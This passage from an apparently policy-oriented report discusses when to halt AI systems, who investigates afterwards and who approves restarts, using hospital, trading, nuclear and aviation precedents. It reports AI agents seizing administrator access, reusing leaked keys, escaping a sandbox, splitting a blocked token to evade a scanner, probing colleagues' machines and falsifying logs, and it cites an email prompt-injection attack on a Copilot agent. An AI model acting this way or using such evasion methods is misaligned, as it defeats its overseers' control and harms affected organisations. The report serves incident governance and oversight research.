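Another remedy is to make most stops small. Hospital software offers a model with its *soft stops* and *hard stops*, described in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*. A soft stop displays a warning that a doctor can usually dismiss. A hard stop blocks the order, or lets it proceed only after a significant step such as consulting a pharmacist. Soft stops seem a poor choice for agents because a busy engineer can dismiss them as easily as any other alarm. They suit cases where the main risk is that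 someone has overlooked a fact.

The stopping rule supports grading halts by size, because a halt that costs less has a lower threshold. The figures below are again invented and assume that each halt would prevent the full $5 million of harm.

| Halt | Cost | Threshold | Who might order it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| End one agent's session | $500 | 0.01% | Anyone who can see the session |
| Stop one workload | $50,000 | 1% | Any engineer on call for safety, security or operations |
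| Withdraw the model from users | $1 million | 20% | A senior person on call |

The assumption often fails. If every copy of a model has learned the same bad behavior, ending one session prevents very little, and only a wider halt works. Reserving wide halts for senior staff would then bring back the delay that the right to stop was meant to remove.

A time-limited hold avoids this problem. The company lets an on-call engineer impose even a wide halt alone, but only for a short period, during which someone more senior must review it. Suppose a two-hour hold costs $5,000 and a real danger would do $2 million of harm in those two hours. Holding the system during the review is then cheaper than letting it run whenever the probability of danger is above 0.25 percent. Evidence too weak to justify a long halt can therefore justify a short hold.

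If the system restarts automatically when the hold expires, anyone who wants it back only has to delay the review. If it stays down, a reviewer who doesn't answer can turn a two-hour hold into a two-day outage. For dangerous systems, it is better to keep them stopped and pass the decision to more senior people until someone makes it. For a service people depend on, the company might allow a limited restart with the risky tools switched off.

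### People who depend on the system

Halting an internal experiment mostly delays the company's work, but halting a model that a clinic uses to sort urgent messages could hurt patients. *C* has to include that harm. If the harm raised the cost of the halt to $2.5 million and the danger stayed at $5 million, the threshold would be 50 percent, and a cautious engineer might rightly let the system run.

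The usual remedy is a fallback, which makes stopping less disruptive. Under the European Commission's trading rules, firms must be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions. They must also have a policy on when to use the kill function, as well as other ways to manage the orders and positions it leaves open. They must review and test these arrangements every year. For an AI system, the fallback could be an earlier version, a different model or staff who do the work by hand. The earlier version is the easiest to arrange but doesn't help if it has the same fault.

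Customers need fallbacks too, because the AI company may not know who relies on its model or for what. A hospital without a manual procedure makes a shutdown more harmful overall, and the engineer at the AI company has no way of knowing this. Sidney proposes that agencies use their AI purchasing contracts to secure rights to intervene, logs and notices of changes. Those contracts could also require the buyer to be able to keep working without the system for a stated period.

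### Whether people use the right

People who have formal permission to stop work may not use it. At Toyota's plant in Kentucky, workers pulled the cord about 5,000 times a day while building 2,000 vehicles, according to the training company Gemba Academy, which took the number from the plant's virtual tour. The figure is second-hand and counts calls for help, most of which may have ended before the line stopped, but it suggests that people will use such a right constantly when they lose little by doing so.

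Other safety advisers want the right used far less, and SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, has published advice that workers should use stop work authority sparingly, as a last line of defence. The two views are compatible if they concern different kinds of stoppage. A factory can welcome thousands of brief interruptions, but if workers often have to stop work to prevent a death, their employer has failed at an earlier stage.

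*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) found that decisions to stop were common at a water utility. Workers made most of them while working out how to do a job, rather than to prevent an accident, and written procedures rarely led to a stop. The finding depends on a broad idea of stopping, including some cases that most people wouldn't call safety stops. On the podcast The Safety of Work, a researcher said he went back through field notes and interviews after the project ended and marked jobs that workers had left unfinished or had asked for help with.

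A broad count may still be more useful for AI companies. Their staff will seldom have to shut down a model in an emergency, but engineers often pause a run because something in the logs looks odd, and these pauses can go unrecorded. In *Ethical, Medicolegal, and Organisational Pressures Shape Patient Safety at Hospital Interfaces*, a study from Romania, staff described catching mismatched labels and wristbands by stopping to check. The errors were prevented, and the episodes never entered the incident system. A company that counts only formal halts could conclude that nobody uses the right to stop, even though people use it every day.

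The Romanian staff also relied on simple rules that let them interrupt a task without a long argument. One intensive care nurse stopped whenever a label didn't match the chart or a patient didn't match the wristband. Similarly, an AI engineer could stop a run whenever an agent used a password nobody had given it or contacted a machine outside the test. The engineer could point to what the agent did and leave the debate about the model's intentions for later.

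Fear of blame is harder to deal with, because it depends on what managers do. Offshore workers have the right to stop work "without fear of reprisal", but a rule can't prevent a supervisor from showing irritation. Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) argues that the cord works only if the supervisor arrives without irritation and the team treats a false alarm as a good catch. This is a practitioner's opinion, but a plausible one. *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) found that stopping depends on the circumstances of the work as well as on individual willingness.

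An engineer whose bonus depends on finishing a training run by Friday has a reason to let it continue, even if her manager is forgiving about false alarms. The company can extend the deadline by the length of any halt made in good faith and charge the lost computing time to a central budget instead of her team's. It should judge her decision to stop the run by what she knew at the time. Contractors and outside testers need the same protection, since they are easier to dismiss and may be the first to see the problem.

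### When the stop should be automatic

Software acts faster than people, and alarm fatigue and career concerns don't affect it. The European Commission's trading rules use it narrowly, for a stop that only requires counting. Firms must limit how many times an algorithm can repeat a strategy, and at the limit the trading system switches off until a designated member of staff re-enables it. Staff decide how to respond to unexpected trading, which someone has to interpret. Real-time alerts about it must reach them within five seconds.

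The same division suits AI. An automatic stop is the right choice when serious harm could occur before a person can respond, software can reliably check the condition that triggers the stop, and halting causes little disruption. Ending the session of an agent that connects to a forbidden network meets this test, as does stopping a hazardous run when nobody has answered an alert within a set time. Withdrawing a widely used model because a classifier flags its tone fails the test, because the signal is unreliable and the halt is highly disruptive. An attacker who learned what triggers such a stop could also shut down the service at will.

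Automatic stops can fail, as OpenAI's did on September 20, so people also need to be able to stop the system by hand. The stop mechanism should run on machines that the agents cannot reach. In July, OpenAI's agents took administrator control of a research cluster, and an agent with that much control might disable a stop mechanism running there, deliberately or by accident.

Overriding an automatic stop calls for more caution than adding one. A trading firm may submit an order that its own controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the override and a designated individual must authorise it, so the trader who wants the order can't approve it alone.

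## Who should investigate after the system has stopped?

After a system stops, someone has to learn enough about the failure for the company to judge whether the system can safely run again. The people best placed to investigate often work for the teams that built, ran or monitored the system, so they may be examining their own mistakes.

### What investigators need to find out

Investigators need a record of what an agent read as well as what it did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes a test in which researchers hid instructions in an email and got a Microsoft 365 Copilot agent to reveal a user's sensitive information. A company that kept the agent's answers but deleted the email would see no apparent cause for the leak.

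Preserved files also helped OpenAI work out what its agents had done in July 2026. The agents had stored material in an outside account, and responders copied the files before removing them from public view. The files included passwords and keys for Hugging Face. When OpenAI called Hugging Face, it learned that the company had already replaced two of these credentials after a break-in there. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Until then, the two companies had been investigating the same incident separately. Affected organisations may hold much of the evidence, which is a practical reason to contact them early.

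Investigators also have to measure how far the damage spread, and their first estimate is likely to be too low. OpenAI searched millions of records from earlier training and test runs for similar behaviour. By October 23 it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. Underestimating the spread can also allow another incident. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left on a shared server and used it to regain administrator access.

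Finding the cause usually takes longest. Safety researchers want to reproduce the behaviour under controlled conditions to learn what triggers it, but models vary from run to run. If a behaviour appears in one run in 1,000, 100 runs give researchers less than a 10 percent chance of seeing it, and they need about 3,000 for a 95 percent chance. Even 3,000 runs may not reproduce it if it arises only when many agents can reach one another, as it did in July.

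### Where the teams' aims collide

Operations staff want to restore the service and security staff want to remove the intruder's access, so both may favour wiping the affected machines immediately. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. Copying a disk before wiping it usually takes little time. If an intruder is still active, responders may have to act before copying the disk, and they should then record what evidence they destroyed.

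Security and safety teams disagree more about the model itself. OpenAI moved the affected weights to restricted storage and removed the copies researchers had been using. This was sensible containment, but it meant the outside reviewers could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. A company can ease this conflict by running a copy on an isolated machine for a fixed number of experiments. Such a run is a limited restart, so the researcher who wants the experiment shouldn't be the only person to approve it.

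Lawyers have good reason to want control over what people write, because an engineer's guess in a chat message can look like an admission in court years later. OpenAI says it retained outside experts, including CrowdStrike, to assist its lawyers. It doesn't explain that choice, but US companies often hire investigators this way in the hope that legal privilege will keep the findings from opponents in a lawsuit. This protection is unreliable. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, partly because the bank would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit.

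Heavy legal control can also make the investigation worse, because staff stop writing things down and the engineers who have to fix the problem may never see the full findings. A reasonable compromise is for responders to keep a factual record of times, actions and model versions, which lawyers may read but not rewrite, and to put legal advice in a separate file. Google's *Incident Response* lists keeping a working record during the response among its basic principles.

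### One commander, several jobs

Someone has to settle these conflicts hour by hour. US emergency services use the *incident command system*, which California's fire agencies developed after the wildfires of 1970, when crews from different agencies had struggled to work together. It gives incidents of any size the same basic structure. The *Incident Command Glossary* (2024) from IACP, an association of police chiefs, defines the incident commander as the person who sets the objectives, orders and releases resources, and is responsible for activities on the scene.

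Technology companies adapted the system for computer failures. *Managing Incidents*, a chapter on *site reliability engineering* (Google's approach to keeping large services running), describes Google's version. The commander keeps track of the whole incident, assigns responsibilities and retains responsibility for any job not given to someone else. An operations lead directs the repair, and a communications lead sends out updates. A 2015 article published by USENIX, an association for computing professionals, also describes a planning role. Planners handle longer-term problems and record how the computer system differs from its normal state, so that staff can reverse temporary changes later.

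Google's rule that only the operations team should modify the system during an incident is especially useful for an AI investigation. If a safety researcher changes a prompt while a security engineer revokes passwords, neither can tell which change stopped the behaviour. The planners' list matters too, because somebody could mistakenly lift an emergency restriction that may have been the only thing containing the model.

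A company may have several incidents at once, all needing the same few experts. Great Circle's *Area Command* (2026), a practitioner's account, recommends appointing a temporary area commander above the commanders of the individual incidents. The area commander sets priorities among the incidents, refers company-wide decisions to executives when necessary, and carries out what the executives decide.

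The executives in this arrangement keep some decisions for themselves, and a company can treat the restart the same way. *Delegation of Authority*, training material from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, explains that an official or chief executive who grants authority to a commander still has ultimate responsibility for the incident. The grant covers specific functions and should ideally be in writing. A chief executive could therefore authorise a commander to contain an AI system, direct the repair and call in staff, but reserve the restart for someone else.

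There are good reasons for someone other than the incident commander to investigate. After two days of little sleep, a commander may badly want the incident to be over. She may also have made choices that the investigation should examine, such as leaving a run going for an hour.

For ordinary software, O'Reilly's *Incident Response* defines resolving an incident as reducing its impact, restoring the service to its previous condition, or both. That works for a crashed server, because customers want the old condition back, but when a company has halted a model for its behaviour, the previous condition may be the problem. Even when someone else approves the restart, the incident commander should present the evidence to them, since nobody else will know the incident as well.

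### What clinical trials do with early results

Medical researchers have long used *data monitoring committees* so that the people running a trial are not the only judges of whether it should continue. In many large clinical trials, such a committee reviews the results as they accumulate. Its members are usually doctors and statisticians with no important stake in the outcome. They can see how patients on the new treatment compare with the others, while the company or agency paying for the trial (the *sponsor*) and the doctors treating the patients generally cannot.

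The secrecy protects the trial, because doctors who knew a drug seemed to be failing might stop enrolling patients, and a sponsor who knew it seemed to be working might change the trial to secure a favorable result. Early results can mislead, so the committee often uses statistical limits that the trial's designers set in advance.

The committee can recommend that the trial continue unchanged, continue with changes, pause enrolment or stop, but the sponsor normally decides. For example, the Women's Health Initiative in the US included two trials of hormone therapy. In 2002 the monitoring committee recommended stopping the trial of oestrogen combined with progestin, after finding that the risks exceeded the benefits, and the government sponsor agreed. The committee could not agree about the companion trial of oestrogen alone, so the National Institutes of Health decided to stop it in 2004.

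An AI company could copy the separation between the people who want a project to succeed and the people who review its warning signs. Like trial sponsors, it could also set up the committee and agree its terms before there is any bad news. The statistical methods would be harder to copy. A trial has a few outcomes that its designers chose beforehand, but investigators of a misbehaving agent may not know what they are looking for until they have read thousands of pages of logs. They need more access and more help from the company's staff than a committee that meets twice a year.

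### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

OpenAI had no such agreement ready in July 2026. It asked METR and Redwood Research for an outside analysis, and they settled the terms on July 29, nine days after OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. The three investigators took no payment and worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

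OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, but virtually all the data came from July 7 or later. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gave the window as July 7 to 13, which fairly describes what the reviewers could study. That window left out nearly all of the earlier events in training and the intrusion into OpenAI's own network on July 19.

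The agreement listed seven questions, one added at OpenAI's request, about which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and how they reasoned. The reviewers did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also agreed to leave out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs.

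Anyone approving a restart would have needed answers on most of the excluded topics. The report came out just before OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run, but it could not show that the fixes worked because nobody had asked the reviewers to check them. The reviewers also had not seen OpenAI's technical report before publication.

Within its scope, the review was fairly thorough. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts (records of agents' reasoning and actions), which its staff had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. It then invited the reviewers back twice. On the last visit they received 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, from a broader search for agents that had used the main message board. To check for gaps, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript behind each. They concluded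 that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board between July 7 and 13. An investigator who depends on a company for evidence can use this kind of check to detect a badly chosen sample.

The reviewers spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for data, but they couldn't take it directly from OpenAI's systems. At least 7 percent of the transcripts contained some entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. The volume of text also forced the reviewers to read it using AI agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, although a human suspect would not normally be allowed to summarise the evidence. Wijk and colleagues caught errors in this analysis and said they could not rule out that the model had misled them.

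A second review ran from July 21 to August 11 and covered OpenAI's monitoring system. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The review found weaknesses, and the two organisations had still not verified the repairs when they published a summary on October 22. For both this review and the Hugging Face inquiry, the public has only OpenAI's word that the repairs work.

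Access and control over publication can also vary independently, as METR's work for OpenAI and its rival Anthropic shows.

| Review | What the reviewers could examine | What the company controlled |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Hugging Face incident | Transcripts, message-board records and interviews | It could redact non-public information, but reviewers could say if something important was missing |
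| OpenAI's monitoring system | Internal code, documents and some staff | It could redact sensitive information, and reviewers could not disclose the redactions |
| Part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | The internal report alone | It could redact or veto the review, but made no redactions |
| METR's placement at Anthropic, announced in October 2026 | Tools and systems broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | It has no right of prior approval, but can make limited redactions |

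*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives the terms of the risk-report review. The terms of the placement are in CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, which reported that six METR employees would take part and could publish on incidents. On paper, the placement is the most independent of the four arrangements. But Anthropic may still redact privileged information, so a company with such terms could hide much of an investigation by running it through its lawyers.

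Some readers thought OpenAI's terms too restrictive for the inquiry to count as independent. One commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates plane crashes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR itself has called for such investigations, which could take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower inquiries could establish basic facts sooner. The OpenAI inquiry worked reasonably well as a narrow inquiry, but it was not a full investigation.

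### Cruise, October 2023

Poor disclosure of an accident can damage a company as much as the accident itself. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering firm that later examined the crash, found that the car's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, which led the car to pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

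Cruise met officials the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for the boards of Cruise and General Motors, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before those meetings. Nobody from Cruise mentioned it aloud. Staff planned to play the video and let the officials see it, but poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly or in full. Cruise also left the dragging out of its statements to the press and its written report to the federal road-safety regulator.

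California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on October 24, saying that the vehicles posed an unreasonable risk to the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise maintained that it had shown the department the full video. The company paused driverless operations nationwide two days after the suspension, more than three weeks after the crash. In November it recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responded to collisions.

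Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership at Cruise, bad judgment, weak coordination, an adversarial attitude towards regulators and a failure to understand how open the company had to be. It did not find that staff had set out to deceive regulators, but the firm worked for the companies it was investigating, which is a reason for caution about its finding on intent. In 2024 Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report.

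At Cruise, as at OpenAI in early July 2026, some employees knew a crucial fact that others needed. An incident commander could have told engineers to write a short list of confirmed facts, starting with the dragging, and required everyone who spoke for the company to use it. Lawyers could still have advised on the wording. The comparison has limits, because Cruise had a video of a single event, while OpenAI's staff had to piece together what hundreds of agents had done. Cruise's failure is harder to excuse because its engineers had already found the most important fact.

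### Learning without blame

An investigation depends on people describing their own mistakes, and they won't speak freely if they expect to lose their jobs. Many technology companies therefore hold *blameless* reviews, in which reviewers assume that people acted reasonably given what they knew and ask what made the mistake possible. Google's *Incident Management Guide* treats learning from failures as a core part of the response, and warns that failures otherwise tend to recur. In OpenAI's case, reviewers would ask what the on-call staff could see when they advised letting the June test continue, and whether anyone had told them what a team saw in May.

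But a company can use the same approach to avoid holding anyone responsible. If investigators always conclude that "the process failed", senior managers never have to explain why they left the process as it was. At Cruise, by contrast, the chief executive resigned in November 2023, and the company dismissed nine other leaders in December. Those departures gave the public someone to hold responsible, but they may have made staff more guarded the next time something went wrong.

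US aviation handles the conflict by giving pilots limited protection when they report their own errors. They can report to a confidential system run by NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally won't penalise them for a violation they report within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. The National Transportation Safety Board also keeps learning separate from punishment. It investigates causes and makes recommendations but can't fine anyone, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

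An AI company could adopt similar limits. It should not discipline an engineer who misreads an alert and says so, but this protection should not cover deleting logs or knowingly switching off a monitor. A separate group should handle discipline. It could gather its own evidence from the logs, but should not use what people told the safety review in confidence. Executives need less protection than on-call staff, because answering for decisions is part of their job and they have more power to change the conditions that led to the mistake.

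Published reports can follow the same principle by naming roles instead of people. OpenAI could have stated whether a security manager, a research lead or an executive approved the July 7 restart. That would not have exposed any individual to public anger.

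## Who should approve the restart, and on what evidence?

Once investigators have reported, someone has to judge whether they have learned enough to restart the system. An engineer who halts an agent at night may have to act on a guess. The restart decision can usually go to people with more authority, because a halted agent does no new harm and there is time to find the right people.

The incident has also changed the risk, because the company now knows that the system can fail in this particular way. The restart is safe only if the repair works. The people who made the repair are poorly placed to judge it, because they will naturally test for the fault they had in mind. They are also likely to be tired, and colleagues who have lost days of work will be asking when the system is coming back. Nuclear plants and airlines have faced the same pressures for decades, and some of their rules came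 from restarts that went wrong.

### The Salem reactor, February 1983

A nuclear reactor has a protection system that shuts it down automatically when a measurement leaves its safe range. At Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey, the shutdown signal had to open at least one of two circuit breakers. On February 22, 1983, the signal arrived and neither breaker opened. Operators shut the reactor down by hand, and the staff who reviewed the event didn't notice that the automatic system had failed. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), their investigation concentrated on the manual shutdown and a related event.

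Three days later, operators were restarting the reactor and had reached 12 percent power when low water in a steam generator triggered another shutdown signal. Both breakers stayed closed until the operators intervened 25 seconds later. An NRC team arrived the next day, and its questions led the plant's owner to re-examine a computer printout from February 22, which revealed the earlier failure. NRC's *Issue 75* explains that a reactor could suffer damage leading to a core melt if it doesn't shut down when it should.

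Evidence of the fault therefore existed before the restart, but nobody was required to study it. NRC's *Salem Restart Evaluation* (1983) found that the plant reviewed every shutdown but had no formal procedure for the reviews. The operators had also cleared the alarm panel on February 22 without noting what had triggered the shutdown signal, and the staff who reviewed shutdowns were not very familiar with the printout.

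An earlier repair had also been falsely reassuring. In January, after a breaker failed at Salem's other reactor, workers cleaned, lubricated and readjusted the tripping devices on the Unit 1 breakers while a manufacturer's representative supervised. The plant's quality inspectors did not review the job because the paperwork classed it as unrelated to safety. Both breakers worked properly on February 20 but failed two days later.

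### What the regulator required

Salem's owner could not decide on the next restart alone. The NRC's commissioners examined the events before allowing it, and their staff divided the remaining work into tasks the owner had to finish before the restart and tasks it could do afterward. The NRC also worked with an outside laboratory on its own inquiry into the cause, as its *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983) describes.

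The owner replaced the tripping devices. The new ones passed 25 tests at the manufacturer and ten more at the plant without a failure. An earlier version of the owner's test plan would have allowed a device to fail if it then worked enough times in a row. The NRC (1983) and its consultant rejected this because even one failure suggested a severe problem in the mechanism. An AI company would make the same mistake if it reran a failed safety test until the model passed.

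Thirty-five successes are also weaker evidence than they look, because a device that still failed one time in 20 would pass 35 tests in a row about one time in six. But the NRC also had a physical explanation. Its investigators could see worn surfaces and poor lubrication on the old devices, and they could check that the new ones had smoother parts. People who retrain a misbehaving model can seldom locate the fault this directly, so they need to rely more on testing, and on barriers that work even if the retraining has failed.

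The NRC accepted some uncertainty about the cause. Workers had lubricated most of the failed devices soon after the second event, after which nobody could reproduce the fault. Its staff concluded that several causes had probably combined, and that the owner had identified them well enough for a restart.

They also wanted to know whether the mistake behind the January repair had occurred elsewhere. The owner reviewed about 15,670 maintenance orders that staff had marked as unrelated to safety. It found that staff had misclassified 35 under the rules of the time and that another 132 lacked adequate documentation. The plant's management problems took longer to fix than the breakers. In late March the NRC reported less progress on the management problems, which it considered more complicated and more important.

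Under Salem's new procedure for reviewing shutdowns, who approved the restart depended on how certain the findings were. The operations manager could approve it if the review clearly showed the cause and found that all equipment had worked as designed. If either point was in doubt, the plant's general manager decided after a committee had reviewed the investigation and made a recommendation. NRC staff asked why the general manager shouldn't decide every time. The owner replied that the general manager or his assistant would always know what had happened and could redirect the operations manager.

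This arrangement is weak because the people in a hurry may also be the ones who say that the cause is clear. Reviewers might well have used the easier route for the February 22 event, since they believed they understood it. The NRC therefore asked that a supervisor who could interpret the printout examine it before every restart. This modest requirement addressed the mistake that Salem's staff had made.

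In July 1983 the NRC extended the lesson to other reactors. NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983) told operators to have programmes that ensured the causes of unplanned shutdowns were "fully understood prior to plant restart". Each operator had to describe:

- its criteria for an acceptable restart;
- who would carry out the review, with what authority, qualifications and training;
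- what information they would use to reconstruct the event, and how they would compare it with the plant's expected behaviour;
- when they would call for an independent assessment, and how they would preserve physical evidence for it.

Operators still allowed exceptions. In a petition, John F. Doherty asked the NRC to require a reactor to go into cold shutdown if its operator could not find the cause of a shutdown within eight hours. He cited the NRC's wider study of the Salem events, NUREG-1000, as showing that Salem had let senior managers authorise a restart without a known cause. Public Service Company of Colorado replied in *John F. Doherty; Petition for Rulemaking, Docket No. PRM-50-40* (1986) that further action was unnecessary because its station manager had to determine that the cause was known and corrected. But the enclosed procedure also let him restart without a positively identified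 cause if he judged that staff had analysed it adequately.

Some exception of this kind is probably unavoidable, because a fault may never reappear and a reactor or model cannot stay off forever over one unexplained log entry. But somebody else should have to agree to the exception, since it applies when the evidence is weakest.

### Inspectors who did not do the work

Sections 121.369 and 121.371 of the US federal aviation regulations require an airline to identify the maintenance jobs that could endanger a flight if done badly. A qualified inspector who did not do the work must check each of these jobs, and answers to a separate inspection unit while doing so.

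The rules also limit who may overrule an inspector. Only a supervisor in the inspection unit, or someone responsible for both inspection and the rest of maintenance, may do so, which excludes a maintenance manager who needs the aircraft back by morning.

An AI company could adopt both parts of this. The engineer who closes a network route would not certify that it is closed, and the researcher who retrains a model would not evaluate its new behaviour. If a safety reviewer refused to approve a restart, only the head of safety, or an executive responsible for both safety and research, could overrule them. In many companies that executive would be the chief executive, who also has to consider revenue. Even so, a research lead would have to persuade someone who is accountable for the consequences, and a written record would make the decision harder to disown later.

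An aircraft inspector can check a bolt's tightness against a maintenance manual, but AI reviewers have no manual for how a model should behave over a week of unsupervised work. They therefore need to be involved before the repair is finished, while they can still influence what the company measures. The system also works only if somebody correctly identifies the jobs that need inspection. At Salem, one wrong entry on the paperwork kept the quality inspectors away.

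### How OpenAI restored a long-running model

In spring or early summer 2026, OpenAI paused a research model that could work on its own for very long periods. The case is useful because the company explained what it tested before restoring access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, describes an exercise in which the model was instructed to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service. But the benchmark's instructions said to submit them to a public page on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results publicly.

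In another case, a scanner detected an access token, which works like a password, and blocked the model. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and put them back together while its program ran. Each step could look harmless to software that checked actions one at a time.

After pausing internal access, OpenAI built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that examines each session as a whole and can pause it. To test the monitor, staff recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model again with the new safeguards. OpenAI reported that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that the ones they missed were all of low severity. It then restored limited internal access, and several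 weeks later said it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

This was a better basis for a restart than a repair alone, which was all OpenAI cited when it resumed its cyber tests on July 7. A replay checks the safeguards against real behaviour, and limited access reduces the harm if they fail. But OpenAI didn't say how many situations it replayed, how many actions the monitor missed or who judged their severity. It also acknowledged that the model might not repeat its misbehaviour in a replay. A replay without incident could therefore mean either that the safeguards worked or that the model didn't misbehave that time.

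Some of the misses also look more serious than "low severity" suggests. In one, the model tried to connect to other employees' machines without a good reason, and failed. In another, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on the machine, but the command timed out. If OpenAI rated these by the harm they did, it credited the safeguards when harm was avoided by luck. A restart decision should also consider what would have happened if the attempts had succeeded.

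OpenAI did not name the person or team that approved the return of access. It did say that when the monitor pauses a single session, the user can examine what happened and continue if it was a false alarm. This is convenient, and the user often knows best whether an odd step makes sense for the task. But the user also wants the result, and someone who has waited two days for a proof may be easily persuaded that a disguised password was a sensible shortcut, especially if the model explains it well.

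A safer rule would let users dismiss warnings about wasteful or confusing behaviour, but send any sign that the system has crossed a security boundary to someone outside the project. The company could also review a sample of the sessions that users chose to continue. If users were nearly always right to continue, it could relax the rule.

### The missing standard

Critics objected that OpenAI had judged its own restart against a standard it had never published. AI companies' safety policies often describe the capabilities that should trigger a pause, but give much less detail about what would justify ending one. A promise to reduce risk to an "acceptable" level leaves open what level is acceptable. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether a company met a standard it had already set or chose one after seeing the results.

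The criticism was fair in July. OpenAI has since disclosed more about its reasoning, including conditions for the August and October restarts. It also took up the idea of a structured argument for safety in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28. Outsiders now have more to examine, but when OpenAI promised to resume only when "confident", it didn't specify how much evidence it would need.

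Nuclear regulation also lacked written restart criteria for years after Salem. *Nuclear Regulation* (1989), a report by the US General Accounting Office, which investigated federal agencies for Congress, assessed how the NRC decided that a plant could restart after a shutdown to correct safety or management problems. It concluded that the NRC's restart actions appeared reasonable but that criteria were needed. Without written criteria, others have little to check a restart decision against, even when the decision is good.

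A company can say in advance what kinds of evidence it will require, who will judge that evidence and what would lead it to refuse a restart, even though it can't write a precise numerical standard for a failure it hasn't imagined. The NRC asked roughly this of reactor operators in 1983. The company should keep some of the test cases private, because engineers could otherwise train a model to pass them without making it any safer.

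### Safety cases

One way to justify a restart is with a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their AI systems are safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. Covering development matters because a training run can be dangerous before the model is deployed.

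The argument for a restart is as important as the evidence. Suppose OpenAI had written a safety case before restarting its cyber tests on July 7. Its main claim might have been that agents could take the tests for a week without reaching anything outside them. To support that claim, staff would have needed to show that agents had no route to the internet, that monitors would detect it if they found one, and that someone would then stop the run in time. Staff could have cited the repaired server as evidence that one known route was closed, but they would have had much less evidence about other routes or about whether the models had learned to look for them. Writing out the argument might have shown the person approving the restart how much evidence was missing.

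A safety case can also be written to justify a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues call documents that merely confirm what an organisation wants to hear "paper safety". They argue that much of the work on AI safety cases focuses on deployment, when developers test a finished model and report that they found no serious problem. Aerospace engineers instead base their case for an aircraft's safety on decisions made throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. The case for restarting an AI system needs a similar account of how the system was developed. If training rewarded a model for probing its surroundings, developers still need to explain what happened to that habit, even if the model tests well after the repair.

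Feakins and colleagues report that Greenblatt, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, has argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The concern is reasonable, since people assigned to argue that a system is safe will tend to find reasons to think so. For a restart, a short document listing the claims, the evidence and the unanswered questions would probably be more useful than a long one written to persuade.

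Someone who did not write the case for restarting should judge it. An internal safety committee can see confidential material and act quickly, but its members work for the same company as the people who want the restart. Outside evaluators are more independent, but they can judge only what the company lets them see, as METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI.

A regulator can have both access and the power to refuse a restart. Under NRC procedures for plants shut down over serious performance or operational concerns, the agency identifies what the owner must fix and checks the fixes before the plant restarts. An older edition of the procedures describes an oversight panel that advised a senior NRC official on whether to approve the restart. The NRC could identify and check the fixes at Salem because it had engineers who understood breakers. An AI regulator with the same legal power but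 no experts would have to accept the company's explanation.

For now, a company could let its own reviewers judge ordinary restarts. For the most serious ones, it could also ask outsiders to examine the case and give them enough notice and access to influence the decision. If the company restarts the system before the outsiders finish, it should say so and explain why it could not wait.

### Should the bar be higher for resuming than for stopping?

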